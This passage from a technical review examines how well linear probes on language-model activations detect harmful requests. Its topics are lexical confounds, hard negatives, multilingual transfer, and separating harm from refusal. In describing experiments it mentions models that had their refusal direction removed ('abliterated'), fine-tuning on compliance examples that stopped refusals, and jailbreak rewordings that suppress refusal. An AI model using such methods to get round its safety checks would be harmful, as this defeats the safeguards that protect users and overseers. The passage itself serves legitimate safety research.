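The probes' advantage over text, 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, shrank to 0.03 for Llama and 0.06 for Qwen2.5 14B, and only the largest model kept all of it. The advantage shrank because the probes also responded to prompts that only sounded harmful, flagging them at a rate 26 to 39 points higher than ordinary instructions. Toxic prompts raised the rate by another 24 to 52 points. The probes therefore respond to something that OR-Bench's labels capture, but for two of the four models, sounding harmful raised the flagging rate more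 than being toxic did.

The XSTest margin should also be interpreted with some caution. The text classifier was trained on at most 450 prompts, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* finds that word-count classifiers need hundreds of labels to become competitive. The classifier has no information about words absent from its training prompts, while activations reflect what the model learned about those words from vast amounts of text. A probe could separate "kill a person" from "kill a Python process" by detecting references to people rather than harm in the request. A baseline that averages the model's own word vectors, like the one Braun used, would test this.

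### Thresholds and successor models

Tsatsos's data also show that a fixed threshold can badly understate how well a probe separates toxic prompts from ordinary ones. The probes ranked the toxic prompts in OR-Bench above ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. But when Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, because these had lower scores than the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The measure that Wang and colleagues applied to HarmBench would suggest that the probes had failed.

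A threshold effect therefore probably explains some of the fall in Wang and colleagues' recall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions at the default threshold, well below their rate for toxic prompts, whereas most of the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts. The cleaned prompts also provide separate evidence that the probes rely on wording.

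Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train a base model further. Each base model had a chat successor and a distilled successor, which was trained on reasoning that a stronger model had written. The probes were not retrained, and their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own weight vector, so rotation into other directions can leave the score unchanged.

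To judge whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels nearly independent of the safety label, with no correlation above 0.23. Thirty-five of these labels cover every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three record whether a prompt begins with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median. Under distillation, the control directions rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the one for length rotated further in every family.

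The controls show that the safety direction was not a special case, but they don't establish what the transferred probe detects. Each successor receives the same words as its base model, so a probe that detects alarming wording could transfer just as well. On the distilled models, the transferred probes still falsely flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless.

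### When removing the words removes the harm

An experimenter who suspects that a probe relies on words can delete the directions that encode those words and see whether the harm signal remains. Erramilli (2026) describes a failed attempt to do this in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark that tests whether estimates taken from a model's internals are good enough to guide decisions, such as which requests to review. One planned task was to distinguish dangerous, usable help from harmless discussion of the same security topic.

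A word-count classifier and a linear probe both solved the task, even when Erramilli held out a whole family of topics. Deleting the lexical directions also removed the harm signal. This couldn't show that the model lacked a separate representation of harm, because the words and the labels overlapped so completely that the deletion would have removed the harm signal either way.

Suppose a model stores harm on one axis and alarming wording on another, and every prompt is either harmful and alarming, at (1, 1), or harmless and mild, at (−1, −1). The wording direction estimated from these prompts is the diagonal between the axes, and adding more prompts of the same two kinds doesn't change it. Deleting that direction moves every prompt to (0, 0), which removes the harm signal even though the model stored it separately.

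Erramilli rejected the task and replaced it with pairs of prompts in which an assistant receives the same request but different permissions. For example, both prompts ask it to delete a file in workspace A, but one grants access to that workspace and the other to a different one. No single word is enough to tell the two kinds of request apart, and a probe on Qwen2.5 7B separated them perfectly. But a classifier given the full text did about as well at deciding which requests to block or send for review, once both scores accounted for the severity of the action. Its average loss was 2.03, compared with 2.16 for the probe, 5.01 for allowing everything and 1.74 for the best possible decisions.

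## How the choice of harmless prompts changes the result

A harm probe learns whatever separates two sets of prompts, so the harmless set partly determines what it detects. Suppose the harmful set contains requests like "How do I make a bomb?". If the harmless set contains prompts like "Name three kinds of fruit", a probe can succeed by detecting crime, explosives or questions that begin with "How". Adding prompts like "How do police make a bomb safe?" to the harmless set makes explosives and the word "How" much less useful for separating the sets.

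Researchers call the harmless comparison prompts negatives. Easy negatives look unlike the harmful prompts, while hard negatives resemble them in wording or topic.

### A score that starts near the ceiling

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked harm probes through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model whose developers released copies saved during training. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset, and the harmless prompts used as easy negatives came from Alpaca. For each of 39 saved copies, they used the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as the probe.

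The AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation and stayed high afterwards. The model could not have learned anything about harm while its weights were still random. But activations computed with random weights still depend on the input words, as Zhang and Bowman found with untrained networks, and the words in BeaverTails differ greatly from those in Alpaca.

Harder tests showed changes that this one did not. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, some early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, although scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. On the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues, which keep the form of a harmful request but not its content, the untrained model scored near chance and copies from later in training generally did better. Paraphrasing the cleaned prompts made some of the early scores high again, probably because the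 harmful and harmless prompts once more differed in sentence structure.

A random-label control didn't reveal the problem. Over 20 runs with shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.512, so the probe on the untrained model would have had a selectivity of nearly 0.4. A probe for truthfulness, by contrast, did not start near the maximum AUROC. Maruyama and Pace think this difference probably comes from the datasets, which seems right.

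### The claim that harm survives translation

Chat models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, asked whether the models fail to recognise harm in these languages or recognise it but fail to refuse. They tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

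Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, but a shift in scores alone doesn't lower the AUROC. They concluded that the models represent harm in these languages, but the signal often falls short of the level that triggers refusal.

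They also have evidence besides AUROC. Adding the direction to the activations restored much of the missing refusal. They also built a classifier from the high-resource data and reset its threshold for each language, using as few as one to four examples of each class. The classifier did better than a random direction calibrated on the same examples. On two other safety benchmarks, the best version for Gemma 2 9B had balanced accuracies of 0.933 and 0.902, though Llama 3.1 8B did clearly worse.

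With 32 examples of each class, the classifier could also control when the model refused. In low-resource languages, this widened the average gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from 34 points in the unmodified models to 54.5.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion, which is that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of these failures. The experiments support that conclusion well, but they don't show that the representation of harm is as good in Amharic as in English, because a weak signal may be enough to separate harmful prompts from easy negatives.

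### Easy and hard negatives in ten languages

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, make this objection and test it. They trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B using English prompts, then applied them without retraining to machine translations in nine languages. The easy condition used harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, while the hard condition took both from XSTest. Each condition had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

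Balani and Panda confuse the two halves of XSTest when they describe the 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues present the 200 contrast prompts as the unsafe half. If Balani and Panda's description were accurate, both of their classes would be safe. However, their counts match the real halves, so they probably labelled the data correctly and only described it wrongly.

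Before running either model, they checked how well prompt length alone separated the classes, scoring shorter prompts as more harmful. The AUROC was 0.688 with easy negatives and 0.534 with hard ones. This means a random harmful prompt was shorter than a random harmless one about 69% of the time in the easy condition and 53% in the hard condition.

This check is easy to run and worth copying, but Balani and Panda conclude too much from it. They say that a probe that separates the halves of XSTest cannot be using length or imperative form. The check doesn't measure imperative form or vocabulary, and Tsatsos's text classifier beat chance on XSTest using wording alone.

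The table gives the AUROC for each language. Resource level refers to how much data was available for training the translation model.

| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
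| Vietnamese | Middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Scores for English barely change, while those for the three low-resource languages fall by an average of 0.276 on Qwen and 0.251 on Aya. No choice of threshold would make the Amharic probe on Qwen useful, and its 95% interval of 0.496 to 0.601 includes chance. The interval for Telugu, 0.666 to 0.899, is nearly three times as wide as 450 prompts should give, so either the interval or the number of prompts is probably misreported.

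The harmful prompts and the layer change along with the negatives. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench in the condition with easy negatives and from XSTest in the one with hard negatives. Balani and Panda also chose the layer with the best English score in each condition, which for Qwen was layer 13 with easy negatives and layer 23 with hard ones. If the later layer is more specific to English, some of the drop could come from the change of layer. Scoring both conditions at both layers would test this.

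### Translation quality and tokens

Poor translation could also explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English with the same system and compared the results with the originals using chrF, which scores how many short character sequences match on a scale from 0 to 100. Languages with lower scores tended to have larger drops, but this correlation depended heavily on Amharic. Without Amharic, the correlation on Qwen weakened from −0.75 to −0.46 and was no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all had chrF scores of about 68, but their drops on Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019.

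This makes generally poor translation an unlikely explanation, but whether a hard negative is harmless can depend on a single word. If the translator takes "Python" for the snake in "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about software may become one about killing an animal. Most of the sentence would still be translated correctly, and translating it back might even restore the original, so a speaker of each language would have to check whether the labels still fit the translated prompts.

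Another possible explanation is that the tokeniser splits text in some languages into many small tokens. Qwen uses 8.19 tokens per English word for Telugu and 1.07 for Mandarin. Languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger drops, but Hindi is an exception. It takes slightly more tokens than Amharic on Qwen (5.34 compared with 5.16) but loses only 0.069, while Amharic loses 0.416.

After controlling for translation quality, the correlation between resource level and the drop is 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya. After also controlling for the number of tokens, it falls to 0.28 (p = 0.47) and 0.42 (p = 0.26) and is no longer significant on either model. The number of tokens isn't significant in that analysis either, and nine languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

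### Translations of the training prompts

A more basic problem is that the test prompts are translations of the training prompts. Balani and Panda trained the probe on all 450 English prompts before scoring the other languages. Each activation vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen and 4,096 in Aya, more than enough for a probe to memorise 450 labels. The probe might then classify a French prompt correctly because its activations resemble those of the English original.

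Memorisation could produce much of the pattern in the table. If Qwen represents French and English versions of a sentence similarly but represents Amharic ones differently, memorised labels will carry over to French but not to Amharic. In the easy condition, the probe can use differences in topic and style between the two datasets, so it doesn't need to match individual prompts. The drop would then partly reflect how closely the model aligns translations in general, not only how well it represents harm.

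A random-label control would be informative here, although it usually provides little information about whole prompts. The experimenter would give each English prompt a random label, train a probe on those labels, and test it on the translations with the same labels. If the probe scored well above 50% in French but not in Amharic, memorisation could account for some of the difference between the two languages.

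The English score has a similar weakness. Balani and Panda used five-fold cross-validation, in which the probe trains on four-fifths of the prompts and is tested on the rest. They do not report grouping the prompts by type. XSTest contains many prompts built around the same wording or idea, so similar prompts could appear in both the training and test sets.

Tsatsos, who kept related prompt types together when splitting the data, got an AUROC of at most 0.931 on XSTest, compared with Balani and Panda's 0.997 and 0.998. The studies also used different models and pooled the tokens differently, so the split may not explain the whole gap. But repeated wording probably inflates the English score. Holding out whole prompt types, together with their translations, would keep similarly worded prompts of the same type and translations of the same prompt from appearing in both the training and test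 sets.

### Moving a probe to matched pairs

The high English score seems to conflict with *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), which found that harm probes do badly on hard negatives even in English. Schwarz trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts from separate sources and got an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on held-out prompts. Schwarz then tested the probes, without retraining, on 163 pairs, each containing a disguised harmful request and a harmless one with the same topic and similar wording. The AUROC fell to 0.590 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.605 for Mistral 7B and 0.690 for Qwen2.5 7B.

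Incorrect labels may explain some of the fall. On 70 pairs where a separate safety classifier agreed with the labels, the scores were somewhat better, at 0.656 to 0.819.

The probes did better at comparing the two prompts within a pair, scoring the harmful one higher in 66%, 72% and 85% of the pairs. For example, suppose the harmful and harmless prompts about poison score 8 and 7, and those about tax score 3 and 2. The probe orders both pairs correctly, but the harmless poison prompt scores higher than the harmful tax prompt, so the AUROC is 0.75. No single threshold can separate the classes, because the topic affects the score more than the harm does. In Schwarz's data, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts would also have flagged 78.5% to 92% of the harmless ones.

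Training the probes on the pairs raised their AUROC to between 0.888 and 0.929, but it fell to between 0.661 and 0.780 when Schwarz held out a whole batch of generated pairs. The AUROC of text classifiers fell further, from about 0.85 to between 0.557 and 0.603, which suggests that each batch had its own verbal cues. The probes trained on pairs also flagged 80% to 100% of the safe XSTest prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts in the pairs.

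The table puts these results beside those of Balani and Panda and of Tsatsos. All are for English prompts.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless from separate sources | Held-out prompts of the same kind | 0.996–1.000 |
| Harmful and harmless from separate sources | Topic-matched pairs | 0.590–0.690 |
| Topic-matched pairs | Other pairs, all batches mixed | 0.888–0.929 |
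| Topic-matched pairs | Pairs from a held-out batch | 0.661–0.780 |
| XSTest | Other XSTest prompts, no grouping described | 0.997–0.998 |
| XSTest | Held-out groups of XSTest prompts | 0.878–0.931 |
| XSTest | Toxic and alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 0.669–0.840 |

The studies' results are compatible. Balani and Panda trained and tested their English probe on hard negatives, while Schwarz trained a probe on easy negatives and tested it on hard ones. The two kinds of hard negatives also differ. XSTest repeats alarming words but often changes the topic, for example from killing a person to killing a process. A probe could therefore do well on XSTest by detecting topic, which helps much less on Schwarz's pairs.

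The activations may still contain the distinction when a probe scores low after such a move. In a later version of the paper, with a new set of 70 pairs, Schwarz tried a probe that gives less weight to directions in which activations ordinarily vary a lot. Without training on the pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on the same three model families. Schwarz had also changed the training data and the way of averaging tokens, so the reweighting may not fully explain the higher score. With thresholds set on the training data, this probe and a similar one still flagged 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless prompts.

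The same caution applies to Balani and Panda's conclusion that the harmfulness representation itself degrades in low-resource languages. They measured how well an English probe transfers, but the model might represent the distinction in Amharic along a different direction, which a probe trained on Amharic hard negatives could find. They also didn't take a direction learned from easy negatives, like the one Aziz and colleagues used, and test it on hard negatives. Their results show that easy negatives can't establish whether harm representations survive translation intact, but not how much of the loss is in the representation and how much is in the transfer.

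## Separating harmfulness from refusal

A probe trained on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered could be detecting either harmfulness or the model's preparation to refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the activations for such a request may reflect both. Using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones makes it harder for the probe to rely on wording, but it doesn't remove this confound.

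Harm and refusal labels often overlap almost completely. In one test, Qwen2 7B refused 98% of harmful prompts from AdvBench. If an experimenter combines 500 AdvBench prompts with 500 harmless ones that the model answers, the two labels match on 990 of the 1,000 items, and a probe that detects only refusal is 99% accurate on harm. The other ten items are harmful prompts that the model answers. The set contains no harmless prompts that the model refuses.

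In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025, revised July 2026), Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected both kinds of discordant prompt and studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They concluded that these models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, mainly at different points in the prompt.

### Two places to read the activations

A chat model receives the user's request in a template that adds markers after the request to end the user's turn and open the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. The activations at both positions can reflect the whole request, because the model computes each token's activations from that token and all the tokens before it. Earlier studies of refusal had mostly used the second position.

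Zhao and colleagues chose the first position after testing the models without the closing markers. Without them, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. This fits their hypothesis that much of the refusal signal forms while the model processes the markers, but the support is weak. A model that receives no sign that the user has finished may continue the request instead of replying to it, which would also lower the refusal rate.

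### Which group the discordant prompts join

At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and of answered harmless ones. They then compared the activation of each discordant prompt, h, with the two averages:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive s groups the prompt with the refused harmful prompts.

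At the last token of the request, harmful prompts that the models answered were on average closer to the refused harmful group, and harmless prompts that the models refused were closer to the answered harmless group, so the activations there seemed to follow harm. At the end of the template the pattern was reversed, and the activations seemed to follow refusal. Zhao and colleagues also tried the positions between these two and the two tokens before the end of the request. The last token of the request was the only position where both the answered harmful prompts and the refused harmless prompts grouped by harm in all three models.

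These averages don't show how many individual prompts fell in the expected group. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the same score gives a better idea. It averages s over all layers at the last token of the request and classifies a prompt as harmful if the result is positive. If the score tracked only refusal, the classifier would get every discordant prompt wrong.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts classified as harmless | Answered harmful prompts classified as harmful |
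|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The separation is clear in Llama 2. In the newer models, only slightly more than half of the harmful prompts they answered are on the harmful side, even though Zhao and colleagues widened the sample used to compute this classifier's harmful average because that improved its results.

Some of these errors may come from the labels. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect unsafe text, classified only 37% to 59% of the same harmful prompts that were answered as unsafe. A chat model is more likely to answer a request that is only mildly or arguably harmful, so the harmful prompts it answers are not a representative sample of all harmful prompts.

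The sources of the prompts are a bigger problem. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers also drew on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, to find harmful prompts that the models answered under the full template. For the last token of the request, they could leave out the closing markers, which made answered prompts easier to find. More of the answered harmful prompts used at that position therefore probably came from the same datasets as the refused ones. A shared source would move the answered prompts closer to the refused harmful group at the last token of the request, and a different source would move them further away after the closing markers. Zhao and colleagues attribute this same pattern to harm and refusal.

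The refused harmless prompts provide better evidence. They all came from XSTest, and the answered harmless group contained other XSTest prompts as well as Alpaca instructions. A shared source could explain why the refused prompts are close to that group at the first position, but not why they are close to the refused harmful group at the second. But there can't be many refused harmless prompts, because each model refuses only some of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Zhao and colleagues don't give the numbers, but the accuracies for Llama 3 and Qwen2 are within a tenth of a percentage point of 11 out of 14 and 11 out of 12, so the groups may be tiny.

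Unsurprisingly, activations at the end of the template vary with whether the model refuses, since the model uses them to choose the first word of its reply, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. The claim that activations at the last token of the request vary with whether the request is harmful is more interesting. This pattern appears in every layer, including the earliest ones, where an activation still mostly reflects the token itself, so part of the grouping may come from how the prompts end.

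### Changing the model instead of the prompts

Another way to create discordant items is to keep the same prompts and change the model so that it stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

The harm score stays about the same while the model stops refusing, but similar results are reported for the refusal representation. If the refusal score also stays about the same, it no longer tracks refusal, and the stability of the harm score doesn't distinguish harm from refusal.

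Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested harm probes on "abliterated" models, from which other people had already removed the refusal direction. These models come from four families and have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were within 0.003 of those on the ordinary chat versions, and probes on base models did nearly as well. High scores on these prompts therefore don't depend on refusal.

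But a probe that detects wording would also keep working after refusal is removed. Llorente-Saguer trained the probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and found that final punctuation alone separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.99. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt had final punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before extracting any activations. Zhao and colleagues also used AdvBench and Alpaca. If their copies differed in the same way, the last token of the request would often have been a full stop in one class and a word in the other.

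Prompts designed to get around refusal are a third source of discordant items. Of the three kinds that Zhao and colleagues tested, two generally lowered the refusal score but sometimes left the harm score high. The third, which rewords the request persuasively, sometimes lowered both. This suggests that a prompt can succeed in at least two ways, by leading the model to represent the request as harmless or by suppressing refusal alone. This interpretation assumes that the harm score measures harm, which is disputed.

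### A question that reverses yes and no

To go beyond grouping, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions as differences between averages:

harmfulness direction = harmful average − harmless average, at the last token of the request

refusal direction = refused average − accepted average, at the last token of the template

Both directions come from largely the same prompts, although their formulas use different labels. The harmful and refused averages both come mainly from harmful prompts that the model refused, and the harmless average comes from harmless prompts that the model answered. The two directions therefore differ mainly in where the researchers read the activations.

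Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Adding the harmfulness direction on harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Refusal alone can't distinguish the directions, since a model might refuse because it now represents the request as harmful or because the direction directly triggers a refusal.

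The reply-inversion task separates these explanations. After the request, the researchers added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. If a direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly", but if it only makes refusal words more likely, the answer should stay "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2.

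| Intervention | Request | Usual answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness direction | Harmless | No | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Subtract harmfulness direction | Harmful | Certainly | Shifts to "No" |
| Add refusal direction | Harmless | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Subtract refusal direction | Harmless | No | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Subtract refusal direction | Harmful | Certainly | Stays "Certainly" |

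The first two rows are the best evidence in the paper. The harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about harm both ways. A direction for refusal alone should not do this, and one that encoded only a final full stop would be unlikely to. Results were similar with differently worded questions and with Llama 3.

The rows for the refusal direction are less informative. In two of the three, the answer stayed the same, which would also happen if the direction had no effect. In the fourth row, the answer changed as one would expect if the direction shifts the model between the words "No" and "Certainly". A more informative test would add the refusal direction to harmful requests. "Certainly" should become "No" if the direction pushes the model towards words of refusal, but should stay in place if it strengthens the model's belief that the request is harmful.

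Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers. When they restricted the refusal direction to the request, it had almost no effect on Qwen2. This supports the claim that the two directions are distinct, because they have different effects even at similar positions. But the refusal direction could also have had little effect there because it came from the end of the template and doesn't fit activations elsewhere.

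The harmfulness direction might also make the model more likely to say yes to anything. All four versions of the question pair "Certainly" with harm, so they don't test for this. Swapping the two answers would test for it, as would asking about something else, such as whether the request mentions food. A general push towards yes seems unlikely, though, because the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

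This task measures how often the model produces a refusal word such as "No". In the discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post that summarises the paper, one reply acknowledges that a steered model may ignore the question and decline to answer. If the count includes only "No", a reply such as "I can't help with that" lowers it and looks like a changed judgment. Counting "No", "Certainly" and other replies separately would avoid this.

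Even a perfect result would separate harmfulness only from refusal. Most harmful prompts in these datasets are about crime or violence, so a direction for illegality or violence would probably also make the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request could cause harm. Testing for this requires attribute controls for illegality and violence.

### Directions for different kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by topic. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The same average for the refusal directions was 0.89. They infer that the model represents harm differently depending on the category, but represents refusal in much the same way for all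 of them.

These cosines are easier to interpret as distances. If all the directions start from the same harmless average, and two categories are equally far from it, at distance d, then the distance between the two categories is

d × √(2 − 2 cos)

If two categories of harm are each a distance d from harmless prompts, they are 0.89d apart when their cosine is 0.6 and only 0.47d apart when it is 0.89. Activations at the end of the request, where the cosine is 0.6, therefore separate topics of harm almost as widely as they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

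Token position may again explain part of this contrast. The last token of the template is the same for every prompt, while the last token of a request varies and often depends on the topic. Noise in the averages would also lower the cosines. An experimenter could check for this by splitting one category at random and computing a direction from each half. If those two directions had a cosine of only 0.65, a cosine of 0.6 between categories would be little evidence that the categories differ.

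In steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the directions of different categories from harmful requests. The direction for the request's own category worked best, which suggests that the differences between the directions are real.

Their classifier also transferred poorly to new kinds of harm. The Qwen2 version detected 20% to 51% of unsafe texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the dataset, such as 50 texts from the sexual category, raised the detection rate to between 83% and 95%. These figures don't include false alarms on harmless texts from the same dataset. The added examples may have taught the classifier the dataset's style as well as its kinds of harm.

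### What an angle of 73 degrees can show

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. Zhao and colleagues regard this as low and take it as a sign that the directions cause refusal in different ways. Llorente-Saguer's measurements show that a large angle can arise even when the prompts and their labels stay the same.

Llorente-Saguer computed directions for harmful versus harmless prompts in two ways, in four chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The first method takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, so a coordinate with values of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3 at three tokens becomes 1.5. The second uses only the last token of the template, which is the usual way to find a refusal direction. Both methods used the same prompts, harm labels, template and layer.

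The directions were 73 degrees apart on average (standard deviation 7 degrees), ranging from 63 to 78 degrees across the four models. Llorente-Saguer also fitted the directions slightly differently, tuning the first to improve its AUROC and using a plain difference of averages for the second. In a related comparison, this tuning rotated the direction by only about 9 degrees on average, so it probably explains little of the angle between them.

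Despite the 73-degree angle between them, each direction also worked on the other kind of activation. The first had a mean AUROC of 0.990 on its own activations and 0.983 on the other kind, while the second had 0.991 and 0.940. If both classes formed round clouds of equal spread, a direction 73 degrees away from one with an AUROC of 0.99 would have an AUROC of only about 0.75. The real activations must therefore vary less along the second direction than round clouds would, or the direction must pick up the difference between the classes in some other way.

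When Llorente-Saguer deleted the last-token direction and fitted new probes, the AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 on last-token activations but changed by no more than 0.02 on pooled activations. The pooled activations therefore contain other information that separates the classes. This information could be the same concept in another form, and Llorente-Saguer says that the measurements can't establish whether there is one feature or two.

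Two harm directions can be perpendicular even when a model has only one concept of harm. For example, a model could compute a single harm signal, store it on one axis at the end of the request, and copy it to a perpendicular axis at the end of the template. Training can have a similar effect. In Gemma 3 1B, Llorente-Saguer found a 73-degree angle between the harm directions of the base and chat versions, using the same labels and extraction method. Few people would conclude from this that the two versions have different concepts of harm.

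The opposite error is also possible. Nearly all the harmful prompts in such a dataset are also refused, so the last-token direction may mostly reflect refusal, even though the experimenter used harm labels. In that case, the angle between the directions would partly reflect two concepts. Measuring the angle can't resolve this while the labels overlap, because whether two directions are orthogonal is a separate question from whether their labels are independent.

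A crossed design would help. Write RH and AH for the average activations of refused and answered harmful prompts, and RL and AL for those of refused and answered harmless ones. At a given position, the two directions are

harm = ½ [(RH − RL) + (AH − AL)]

refusal = ½ [(RH − AH) + (RL − AL)]

The first comparison is between harmful and harmless prompts with refusal held fixed, and the second is between refused and answered prompts with harm held fixed. Making both comparisons at the end of the request and at the end of the template gives four directions. If the angles come only from the extraction, the harm direction should differ between positions much as it does in the simple model. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the harm direction should be long at the end of the request and short at the end of the template, and the refusal direction should show the reverse. The four groups of prompts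 (harmful or harmless, refused or answered) would need the same mix of sources, or the directions would again include differences between datasets.

Siu and colleagues tried part of this design. They computed a direction at the end of the template from harmful and harmless prompts, both refused, and it did not reliably make models refuse. Holding refusal fixed apparently removed much of the direction's power to cause refusal, as expected if that power usually comes from a refusal signal.

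### A harm direction that followed the last token

A harm direction can also serve as a control in a study of refusal. If a result holds for the refusal direction but not for the harm direction, researchers have some reason to think the result is specific to refusal. This works only if the harm direction really measures harm.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built such a control but stopped using it. They trained 75 one-billion-parameter language models, three on each of 25 datasets, and gave them all the same safety training. In 71 of the 75 runs, the last token of the instruction explained nearly all the variation in how far prompts lay along the harm direction, so the control couldn't single out refusal.

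They measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation that remains between groups after sorting the prompts by their last token:

η² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation

The values of η² were between 0.97 and 0.99. Suppose that all prompts ending in a full stop have projections near 5 and all those ending in a question mark have projections near 1, whether or not they are harmful. Then η² is close to 1, and the direction is almost entirely a measure of punctuation.

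η² can also be high simply because the prompts have many different last tokens. If every prompt had a different last token, each group would contain one prompt and η² would be 1. With n prompts and k different last tokens, the expected value of η² is (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1) when the tokens have no relation to the projections. For 200 prompts with 100 different last tokens, this is about 0.5. An experimenter should therefore compare η² with this baseline, or shuffle the last-token labels and recompute it.

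Chang and colleagues' finding doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' work. Zhao's models are seven to eight times larger, and their harmfulness direction changed answers to a question about harm, which would be surprising if it encoded only the last token. But Zhao's direction comes from the same position in the prompt, so the same check would be worth running on it too.

An unreliable control can create a false result as well as hide a true one. Suppose the refusal directions from different training runs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the harm directions have only 0.3. Researchers might conclude that refusal is unusually consistent between runs. But if the harm direction tracks the last token rather than harmfulness, they have compared refusal with punctuation and final words, and they cannot tell from this comparison whether refusal is more consistent than harm.

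Before using a harm direction as a control, researchers should test it as carefully as the direction it is meant to check. It should separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that end with the same token, including on prompts from new sources. It should also classify prompts by harm rather than refusal when the two differ, as when a model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. Adding the same neutral closing sentence to every prompt would give them all the same last token, though the direction could still reflect other differences in wording.

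## How far definitions of harm disagree

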